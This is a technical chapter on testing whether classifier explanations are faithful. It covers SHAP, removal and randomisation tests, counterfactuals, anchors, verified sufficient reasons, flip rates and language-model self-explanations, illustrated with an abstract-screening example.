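Even complete knowledge of the model would not determine which attributions are correct. We know exactly how the either-word and both-words models work, yet SHAP and a deletion test give "placebo" different scores. An evaluator has to define "importance" before working out the correct scores to test against.

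It is also easy to use the wrong answer key. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula:

$$\text{score}=850+2.5\,\text{history}-15\,\text{inquiries}-4\,\text{delinquencies}-100\,\text{utilisation}$$

Li then trained five kinds of model on the data, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each. In the formula, utilisation (the share of available credit in use) has a slightly larger average effect than delinquencies, 25 points against 24. SHAP gave the same order for a random forest but reversed it for a convolutional neural network, with 22.6 for utilisation and 25.4 for delinquencies. Li concludes that the data alone cannot show which explanation reflects the truth. But the five models may weigh the features differently, in which case SHAP could be right about all five. Li defines faithfulness as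 how closely an explanation matches the relationships in the data, but someone asking why a model gave an item its label needs an explanation that closely matches the model.

### Removing or keeping the top-ranked features

Removal tests compare the score of an item with the score of a cut-down copy. Let *r* be the features that the method ranks highest, *x* \ *r* the item without them, and *f* the score for the label that the model originally gave. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures in 2020 for ERASER, a collection of text datasets for testing explanations:

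$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the score. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because keeping only those features should barely change the score. Dasgupta and colleagues use the term "sufficiency" for a different measure, which compares different items to which the same explanation applies.

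In the screening example, the results for an abstract that contains both words are:

| Top-ranked features | Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "placebo" | either-word | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "placebo" | both-words | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| "placebo" and "randomised" | either-word | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "placebo" and "randomised" | both-words | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

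Under the either-word model, "placebo" is enough for the label but not necessary, so naming it alone passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test. Under the both-words model, it is necessary but not enough, so the results are reversed. An explanation that names both words gets perfect scores under either model, although only the second requires both words for the label.

A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. An abstract missing its ten most important words is no longer normal English, and a chest image with a grey rectangle in the middle doesn't look like any real patient's. If the score drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unnatural input. This affects the sufficiency test more, since it may leave only a handful of words. In Covidence, a record that short would not reach Cochrane's classifier.

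A partial remedy is to delete the same number of words at random and compare the falls in score. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 without the five top-ranked words and to 0.5 without five random ones. Then most of the fall has nothing to do with the ranking. This control is imperfect because losing a verb damages a sentence more than losing an adjective. The test also favours methods such as LIME, which fits its coefficients to copies of the item with words deleted. Those coefficients already reflect how the model responds to broken text, which helps LIME score well on a removal test.

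Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019, called remove-and-retrain. The tester removes the top-ranked features from the data and retrains the model, so that it has been trained on inputs with gaps. If the features mattered, accuracy should fall. But the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose "randomised" and "placebo" always occur together and the original model checks only for "placebo". An attribution method correctly ranks "placebo" first, the tester deletes it everywhere, and the new model learns to use "randomised" instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the test counts a correct explanation as a failure. Krishna and colleagues also object that people often need explanations of models they cannot access and therefore cannot retrain.

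### Randomising the weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. If an explanation stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it cannot be showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test for saliency maps, which are heat maps of each pixel's estimated importance.

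They randomised each network layer by layer, beginning at the output, and compared the map at every stage with the original. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. The results differed sharply between methods:

- Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map.
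- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps did not change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by Grad-CAM, failed too.
- Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the correlation between the old and new rankings of the signed values fell to zero almost at once.

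The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a white digit shows up even if the network has learned nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training set, reaching over 95% accuracy on it, but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. An analyst who saw only that picture could easily think the model was competent. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

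The failures are less clear-cut than they first seemed, because whether a method fails depends partly on the images. In a photograph of a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With these images, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Judging maps by eye is still unreliable, because a network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing map.

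Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map shows what the model uses. A program that used the weights only to seed a random choice of pixels would pass, because its map would change completely with every set of weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers. The maps changed a good deal after randomisation, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

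*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the methods that failed Adebayo's tests had done very well on other measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because randomisation, removal and retraining each test a different requirement, and researchers who use different tests can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same method is faithful.

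### Planting a known shortcut

Another approach is to train a model so that the tester knows at least one feature it relies on. The tester adds an artificial cue to the training data, such as a code word in every abstract labelled "include", so that the model learns to use it. A faithful attribution method should then rank the code word at or near the top.

Another task in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* similarly used images containing two pictures, where the tester knew which one determined the label. When that picture was an espresso, Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for networks trained for other purposes covered both pictures.

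The tester has to confirm that the model uses the cue by removing the code word from some abstracts and checking whether their labels flip. Otherwise, a low rank for the code word could mean that the model relied on better evidence elsewhere. A code word is also easy to find. A screening model might instead respond to a dry writing style throughout the abstract, in which case no single word would stand out. The tester also knows what to look for, whereas a researcher who sees "multicentre" at the top of a list has to decide whether it is a shortcut or legitimate evidence. Above all, the model with the planted cue is specially trained, and a method that succeeds on it may do worse on the model a company sells.

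### Same explanation, same label

The consistency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues tests explanations by comparing items. It is the probability that another item with the same explanation, *e*(*x*), also gets the same label:

$$m^{c}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

This test needs only labels and explanations, so it works with black-box access, and it creates no artificial inputs. But it requires explanations to repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and estimated the consistency of four ways of highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.69, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting every word scored 0, although its true consistency is 1, because no two reviews were identical and the estimate counts an item as zero if no other item has the same explanation.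 Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with perfect consistency from one with a consistency of 0.5.

SHAP has the same problem. Its values always add up to the item's score minus a fixed average, so two items with identical values must have the same score and label, which makes its consistency perfect by definition. Yet the consistency estimates on six datasets were between 0 and 0.03, because two items almost never share the same long list of decimals. When Dasgupta and colleagues kept only the signs of the top five features, the estimates rose to between 0.35 and 0.89, but these were for a simplified explanation that no longer guarantees that matching items have the same label.

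A perfect consistency score may mean little. A program that put a red dot on every included abstract and a blue dot on every excluded one would get a perfect score, but nobody would learn anything about the model from the dots.

### When methods disagree

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so the choice of test may matter more. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models as part of their jobs. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales, but they cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

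Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The study compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods on four datasets: risk assessments of criminal defendants, credit applications, news sentences and photographs.

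The methods disagreed more about the news sentences than about the defendants and credit applications. For the top 11 words of a sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure can overstate disagreement because it counts only words in the same place on both lists, so two lists that share ten words but are shifted by one place score zero. That can't explain all the disagreement, which Krishna and colleagues call severe on all six measures. However, the gradient methods' rankings of all the words correlated strongly with one another.

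Feature agreement was higher for the defendants, but there the measure overstates how well the methods agree, because the data had only seven features and the comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71. For the same model, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

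For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

A gradient measures the slope at the item, and SHAP measures a difference from the baseline, so both can be correct about the same model and still rank its features differently. It is a mistake to treat the two rankings as competing answers to one question. The figures are dated because the text classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have largely replaced, and they are weak evidence of how often the methods would disagree on a current language model. However, the cause of the disagreement is in the formulas, so it is present whatever the model.

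Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right either. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly in these experiments, as expected, since SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal of training, with a setting for how much disagreement to allow. This might make models easier to explain, or it might lead the methods to make the same mistakes, and the amount of agreement cannot show which has happened.

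In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An explanation method that looks accurate on average can still work badly for some people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the simple model behind an explanation gives the same label as the classifier, which they call fidelity. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, explained the models with LIME and other methods, and compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race.

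| Dataset and groups | LIME fidelity of the worst-served group, in points below average: neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| bar exam results, five racial groups | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| income above $50,000, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| reoffending, two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The gaps were small for logistic regression, which LIME's linear models can imitate well. The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. In the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below the average, so it must make up about two-thirds of the records.

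Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that such gaps can hide discrimination. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women, but the simple models that explain it approve 50% of each. Someone who judged the classifier by its explanations would see no difference between the sexes. The simple models' approval rate is 10 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, and the difference between these errors equals the 20-point gap they hide.

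Retraining LIME's linear models with extra weight on the examples they got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but only because its values always add up to the score. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to a subset of features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

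Fidelity in this sense is a weak test. If LIME counts all four versions of the two-word abstract equally, its linear model gives each word a coefficient of ½ under both screening models. For the abstract with both words, it predicts 1.25 under the either-word model and 0.75 under the both-words model. Both predictions are above a threshold of 0.5, so they match the label "include" and fidelity is perfect in each case. Yet the coefficients are identical, even though removing one word changes only the both-words model's label.

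### Heat maps and radiologists

Medical imaging has produced some of the most detailed evidence, because radiologists can mark where the disease is on an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' marks for ten common conditions. Every method did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, which quotes the conclusion that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The 2022 paper reports that Grad-CAM fell furthest short on small abnormalities with complex shapes, and that its maps were closer to the marks when the classifier was more confident.

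The finding still holds for a newer kind of classifier. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline of the abnormality. For 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford, the point was inside 57.5% of the time with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it was inside the outline 88.8% of the time. DenseNet-121's rate across all annotated findings fell to 32.7% on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam. The rate was again higher for large abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart, for which it was 96.4% at the hospital that supplied the training data.

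A comparison with radiologists cannot establish whether a map faithfully shows what the model used. When a map misses the lesion, it may be wrong about a model that did use the lesion, or right about a model that used something else, such as a tube in the patient's chest. A match is ambiguous too, because a method that highlights any unusual patch would often highlight a lesion whether or not the model used it.

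A further comparison sometimes makes one reason more likely. For DenseNet-121, the hottest point lay inside the outline more often for findings that the classifier had flagged (68.7%) than for findings in general (54.1%), as expected if correct flags depend on the lesion. For the transformer, it lay inside less often for flagged findings (15.1%) than for findings in general (36.8%). *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* concludes that Grad-CAM explains the transformer poorly. That is plausible, but the transformer could also have been relying on evidence outside the outlines. Covering the lesion and running the classifier again would test this more directly. The link with confidence in Saporta's study is similarly ambiguous, because a large, obvious lesion is easier both to detect and to highlight.

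The score also depends on how overlap is measured. *SHAMSUL* (2023) used intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the map and the expert's outline by the total area they cover. Grad-CAM scored 0.35 for one example of lung opacity, where its region was much broader than the expert's. A broad region can contain the whole lesion and still score low. Part of Grad-CAM's low score here comes from the coarse resolution of its maps.

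*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports better results, with an average overlap of 0.72 between its maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the gain may have come from reading the scans a second time. Even if the maps did improve accuracy, they could have helped the radiologists without being faithful to the model.

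Other studies measure plausibility more openly. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM's maps resembled their gaze about as closely as the radiologists' gaze patterns resembled each other. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images the model had classified correctly, so the review did not test the maps a doctor would see when the model is wrong.

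### Tests of practical effect

In a survey of 617 explainability papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete effect, such as better debugging or the discovery of a shortcut. 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11% claimed a study with human users. The survey used a language model to record these claims and did not assess whether the experiments were sound. A paper can show an effect without human subjects, for example by using an explanation to improve a model's accuracy, but showing that explanations help doctors or screeners requires testing them with those users.

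Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners. Of these, 35.3% had used a quantitative measure to check their explanations, and 44.1% said they had not known how to check the explanations' quality.

### What a pass permits someone to claim about one item

Most of these tests assess a method across many items or on specially built models, but a researcher usually has to defend one label. Suppose a classifier gives an abstract a score of 0.9 and an attribution method ranks "placebo" first. The researcher deletes the word, resubmits the abstract, and gets 0.3. This shows that the score depended on "placebo", at least compared with the same abstract without the word. If the threshold is 0.5, the deletion also changed the label. The test doesn't show that "placebo" was the only word that mattered, or that it would matter in another abstract.

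If she relies instead on a good average comprehensiveness over 1,000 abstracts, she can say only that the method tends to find influential words, and her abstract may be an exception. After a weight-randomisation test, she can say that the method's output depends on what the network learned. After a planted-shortcut test, she can say that the method found a cue of that kind in a model trained to use it. If her abstract's explanation has a consistency of 0.9, she can estimate that nine in ten abstracts from the same collection with that explanation get the same label. If a second method also ranks "placebo" first, or an expert agrees that the word is good evidence, she can report that too, but neither shows that the score would fall without the word. If she resubmits the abstract without "placebo" and the score stays at 0.9, the word was not necessary for that score, however well the method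 performed on other items.

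## Counterfactuals, rules and direct tests of the input

Many methods work by changing the item, running the classifier again and recording the new label. The simplest example is deleting a word, such as "placebo", from an abstract and resubmitting it. A counterfactual explanation reports a change that flips the label. A rule or a sufficient reason reports which parts of the item keep the label the same when the rest changes. A flip rate measures how often the label changes when one feature does.

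### The nearest change that flips the label

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. The explanation lists the values that led to a score and gives other values that would have led to a different one, with everything else held constant. Ideally it changes the item as little as possible, so finding it is an optimisation problem:

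$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original item, *x′* the changed one, *f* the score, *y′* the target score and *d* the distance between the two items. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The search solves for *x′*, raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. Different runs can end at different answers, and the researchers suggest offering people more than one.

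The nearest answer also depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's usual variation in the data:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD<sub>*k*</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median distance of its values from their median. This measure tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

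The choice of distance measure can strongly affect the counterfactual explanation, even for the same model and the same item. To compare measures, researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average (GPA) and admission test score (LSAT). The network predicted below-average grades for one student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT of 18.3. With plain squared distances, the nearest change that would give an average prediction was a GPA of 8.4 and an LSAT of 20.6. Dividing the squared distances by each feature's spread gave a GPA of 2.9 and an LSAT of 34.1. The measure the researchers recommended left the GPA unchanged and raised the LSAT to 34.9.

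A GPA of 8.4 is also impossible on the usual four-point scale. The search at first set race, coded as 0 or 1 in the data, to values such as −0.4. Limiting each feature to permitted values removes such errors but still allows unrealistic combinations. In a second example, about diabetes risk, one woman's explanation was that her score would have been 0.51 with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3. This changes her insulin but not her glucose or weight, although in a real patient all three might well change together. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, which may affect one entry at a time.

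Counterfactuals are even harder to use for images, because changes too small for anyone to see can give a photograph an entirely different label. Finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding the nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for images. An invisible change that flips the label is useful to someone testing the model's robustness, but it would not tell a radiologist which part of a scan mattered.

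A feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still affect the score. For both black students in the law-school example, the nearest permitted counterfactual changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. For the three white students, the counterfactuals changed only the LSAT. Someone who saw only those three counterfactuals could easily conclude that the network ignored race.

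Words cannot be adjusted gradually, so counterfactuals for text usually delete or rewrite them. Martens and Provost, for example, removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult". For the screening abstract that contains both "randomised" and "placebo", the both-words model has two equally near counterfactuals, each with one word deleted. The either-word model has only one, with both words deleted. These counterfactuals distinguish the two models, which SHAP with an empty baseline cannot do.

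### Counterfactuals written by the model itself

A researcher can also ask a language model to rewrite an item so that the model's label for it changes. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version of this in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* They had GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B each label reviews as positive or negative and name the words that mattered most. They then masked those words and asked the same model to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, then label the result.

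| Reviews | Average length in words | Words replaced | Labels flipped, GPT-4o | Labels flipped, LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 11 | 3 | 93% | 93–96% |
| single sentences about films | 18 | 3 | 81–85% | 91–92% |
| full film reviews | 213 | 3 | 44–46% | 65–71% |
| full film reviews | 213 | 5 | 68–70% | 72–80% |

The ranges cover three prompting methods, two of which also had the model write a full counterfactual. Tan and colleagues conclude that writing one can help the model choose important words. But they used only 100 reviews per dataset, so GPT-4o's improvement from 44% to 46% on the full film reviews is a difference of two reviews.

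The models may have named the right words in long reviews despite the lower rates, because a long review can state its verdict several times and three replacements can leave plenty of evidence for the original label. Three words make up more than a quarter of the average Amazon review, so replacing any three might change the label, and the experiment had no comparison with randomly chosen words. Models may do better when they can edit freely. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, which found high success rates on tasks with few labels. GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B are now old models, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

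For a single item, the average success rate hardly matters, because the researcher can use one more call to check whether the rewritten text gets a different label, without trusting the model's account of itself. She also has to compare the two texts, because rewriting the whole abstract could flip the label without showing which part mattered.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule under which a classifier almost always gives the same label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a classifier that labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive. The anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". If both are present, the label will almost always be positive, even if the rest of the sentence changes.

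To test a rule, the method makes altered copies of the item that still satisfy it. For text, it swaps other words for similar ones of the same grammatical type. The precision of a rule *A* is the share of these copies that keep the original label, and its coverage is the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies:

$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\big(f(z)=f(x)\big)\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\big(A(z)=1\big)$$

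*D* is the distribution of altered copies, and *D*(· | *A*) is the same distribution restricted to copies that satisfy *A*. The method searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. *A Sea of Words* (2022), which analyzes the method on text, instead measures coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor's words. In one of its examples, the anchor applies to 12% of reviews.

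The precision usually can't be calculated exactly, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a rule only when the samples show, with high statistical confidence, that the precision is high enough. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, keeps the one that gives the highest estimated precision and repeats. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to have higher coverage.

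Anchors can reveal faults that a label alone does not. Ribeiro and colleagues showed a question-answering system a photograph of a dog and asked, "What animal is featured in this picture?" The system correctly answered "dog", but the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" when they asked, "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

In the screening example, the rule "contains 'placebo'" has a precision of 1 under the either-word model. The rule "contains both words" has the same precision but is longer and applies to fewer items, so the method returns the single-word rule. It could equally have returned "contains 'randomised'", and a user who sees only one of these rules will not know about the other.

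Under the both-words model, the precision of "contains 'placebo'" depends on how the method alters the abstract. If half the altered copies keep "randomised", the precision is 0.5 and the rule fails. If 96% keep it, the precision is 0.96 and the rule passes, although the model still requires "randomised". An anchor's precision therefore applies only to the set of altered copies used to measure it, and could be quite different on real abstracts.

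### Sufficient reasons with a proof

Formal methods replace sampling with proof. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied them to machine-learning models in 2019 under the name abductive explanations. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give the general definition. A set of features *S* is a sufficient reason for a label if fixing those features guarantees the label under every permitted change to the others:

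$$\forall x'\in\Omega(x):\quad \big(x'_i=x_i\ \text{for all } i\in S\big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

In this formula, *f* is the label, and Ω(*x*) is the set of permitted variants of the item. The reason is minimal if dropping any single feature would break the guarantee. An item can have several minimal reasons of different sizes. In one of Boumazouza's examples, fixing the second and third features guarantees the label, and so does fixing the first alone.

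The usual procedure starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same whatever values the released features take. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a variant with a different label, the procedure fixes the feature again. Under the either-word model, releasing "placebo" cannot change the label while "randomised" is fixed, but releasing "randomised" as well could. The minimal reason is therefore "randomised", or "placebo" if the procedure releases the words in the opposite order. Under the both-words model, the only minimal reason contains both words.

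The guarantee covers only the permitted changes. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets every free feature take any value in its range. Work on images often permits only a limited change to each pixel, and a proof under that limit does not show what would happen if someone covered the pixels completely.

Proof also takes a lot of computation. The verifier has to solve an NP-hard problem, so its running time can grow exponentially in practice. The standard procedure queries the verifier once per feature. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) timed a method of this type on images of up to 50 by 50 pixels, which required up to 2,500 queries per image, and used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units to limit timeouts.

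According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), truly minimal reasons are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear units. When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the standard procedure keeps that feature in the explanation, even though it may be irrelevant. For a network with about 230,000 units, this procedure produced an explanation of one handwritten digit that covered a large part of the image. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort features into three groups: those the verifier proves irrelevant, those for which it finds a label change, and those it cannot decide. With this looser definition, they obtained useful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of units.

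Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate approximate limits on the network's output, which lets them discard many pixels at once. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. They claim to have produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends formal explanation to more types of network, so far in proof-of-concept experiments. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that the queries that all such methods rely on "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". Verification also requires the network's weights, so a researcher who rents access to a language model could not use these methods even if they were fast enough.

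### Measuring a flip rate

With black-box access, a researcher can replace one feature many times and count how often the label changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define this flip rate, which they call interventional influence, as

$$\Delta_j=\Pr_{v\sim P_j}\big(M(x^{\setminus j,v})\neq M(x)\big)$$

*M*(*x*) is the model's original output, and the other term is its output after replacing feature *j* with *v*, which is drawn at random from a set of replacements *P*<sub>*j*</sub>. In the paper's example, a model predicts which of two candidates a manager will hire. One candidate is late, and the job requires punctuality. Changing "White man" to "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, so the flip rate for identity is 0. Removing the punctuality requirement does change it, so the flip rate for that requirement is 1.

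The estimate is the share of *n* trials in which the label flips. Its sampling variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of this. It is largest when the true rate is 0.5. The table also gives the highest true rate compatible with seeing no flips, at 95% confidence.

| Trials per feature | Standard error at a true rate of 0.5 | Highest rate compatible with no flips | Calls for 20 features |
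|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 63% | 60 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 26% | 200 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 10% | 600 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 2,000 |

A feature that flips the label half the time has a one-in-eight chance of producing no flips in three trials. The estimated flip rate would then be zero, and the variance formula would also give zero, making the estimate look certain. The third column is a better guide in that case.

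Zhang and colleagues used three trials per feature, which took about 14,000 calls per model for 800 questions. They were studying how to score models' reports about their own reasons over many questions, where sampling errors partly cancel out. In a check on 30 questions, five trials gave estimates very close to those from ten. But ten trials still leave a standard error of 0.16 at a true rate of 0.5, so the check is weak support for using so few trials to explain a single label.

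The variance formula applies when each trial draws its replacement independently. If the only change is a deletion, and the system always gives the same text the same label, the flip rate is either 0 or 1 and one trial is enough. Hosted systems sometimes give the same text different labels, and then some flips have nothing to do with the feature.

A flip rate also depends on the replacements. A language model may keep the label "include" if "placebo" becomes "sham treatment", but switch to "exclude" if it becomes "no comparison group". The flip rate would be 0 with the first phrase and 1 with the second, and both rates would be correct. When Zhang and colleagues generated replacements in other ways, their average scores changed little, but the estimates for individual features changed noticeably. Scores also changed when they divided the input into fewer, larger features. They therefore call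 the measure "protocol-relative", and researchers who report a flip rate also have to report the replacements and how they divided the input into features.

### When changing one feature finds nothing

Under the either-word model, deleting "placebo" or "randomised" alone gives a flip rate of 0, so a researcher who tests one word at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Their influence shows only when both are deleted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing single features cannot detect such interactions. Verifiers have the same problem, and Boumazouza and colleagues warn that two features can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical".

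This redundancy is likely in real abstracts, which may use "randomised" in the title, "randomly assigned" in the methods and "placebo-controlled" elsewhere. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Twenty phrases make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. At 100 random replacements each, the pairs alone would take 19,000 calls.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a similar estimate for continuous features. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels on an X-ray by 5% can change a model's output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 random tests have a more than 90% chance of detecting such an effect and never report one that isn't there. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features, but this brute-force search has a guarantee for this question that SHAP and Integrated Gradients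 lack.

A search that takes less computation follows the same order of steps as the formal procedure. The researcher deletes one phrase at a time and leaves it out if the label stays the same. If the label changes, she restores the phrase before trying the next one. Twenty phrases take 20 calls if the system is consistent, and the shorter text that remains still gets the label. For the either-word model, the last word left is "placebo" in some orders and "randomised" in others, so repeating the search in a different order can reveal the redundancy. However, each step tests only one altered text, whereas a verifier covers every permitted one. The remaining phrases are sufficient when all the others are missing, but different wording elsewhere might still change the label. The final text may also be too fragmentary to resemble anything the model normally receives.

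If a system always gives the same input the same label, an edit that flips the label proves that the label depended on the part that changed, relative to the chosen replacement. The flip does not identify the process that produced the label. For example, deleting "placebo" might make a language model exclude an abstract because the model had treated the word as evidence of a controlled trial, or because it had needed the word to recognise a published trial from its training data.

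## Asking a language model why it chose a label

A researcher who labels abstracts with a language model can also ask the model why it chose a label. The reply is a self-explanation, a language model's account of its own label. It requires only black-box access and at most one more message, and it is written in sentences that a co-author or an ethics board can read. But a fluent sentence about study design looks the same whether or not the label depended on study design.

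### Before, with or after the label

Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. The position of the reasons therefore settles whether they could have influenced the label:

- Reasoning written before the label, often called a chain of thought, is part of the text from which the model produces the label. It can influence the label, but it may leave out other things that did so too.
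- Reasons given with the label come in the same response. If they follow the label, they cannot have influenced it.
- Reasons requested afterwards answer a new message, and the label is already fixed when the model writes them.

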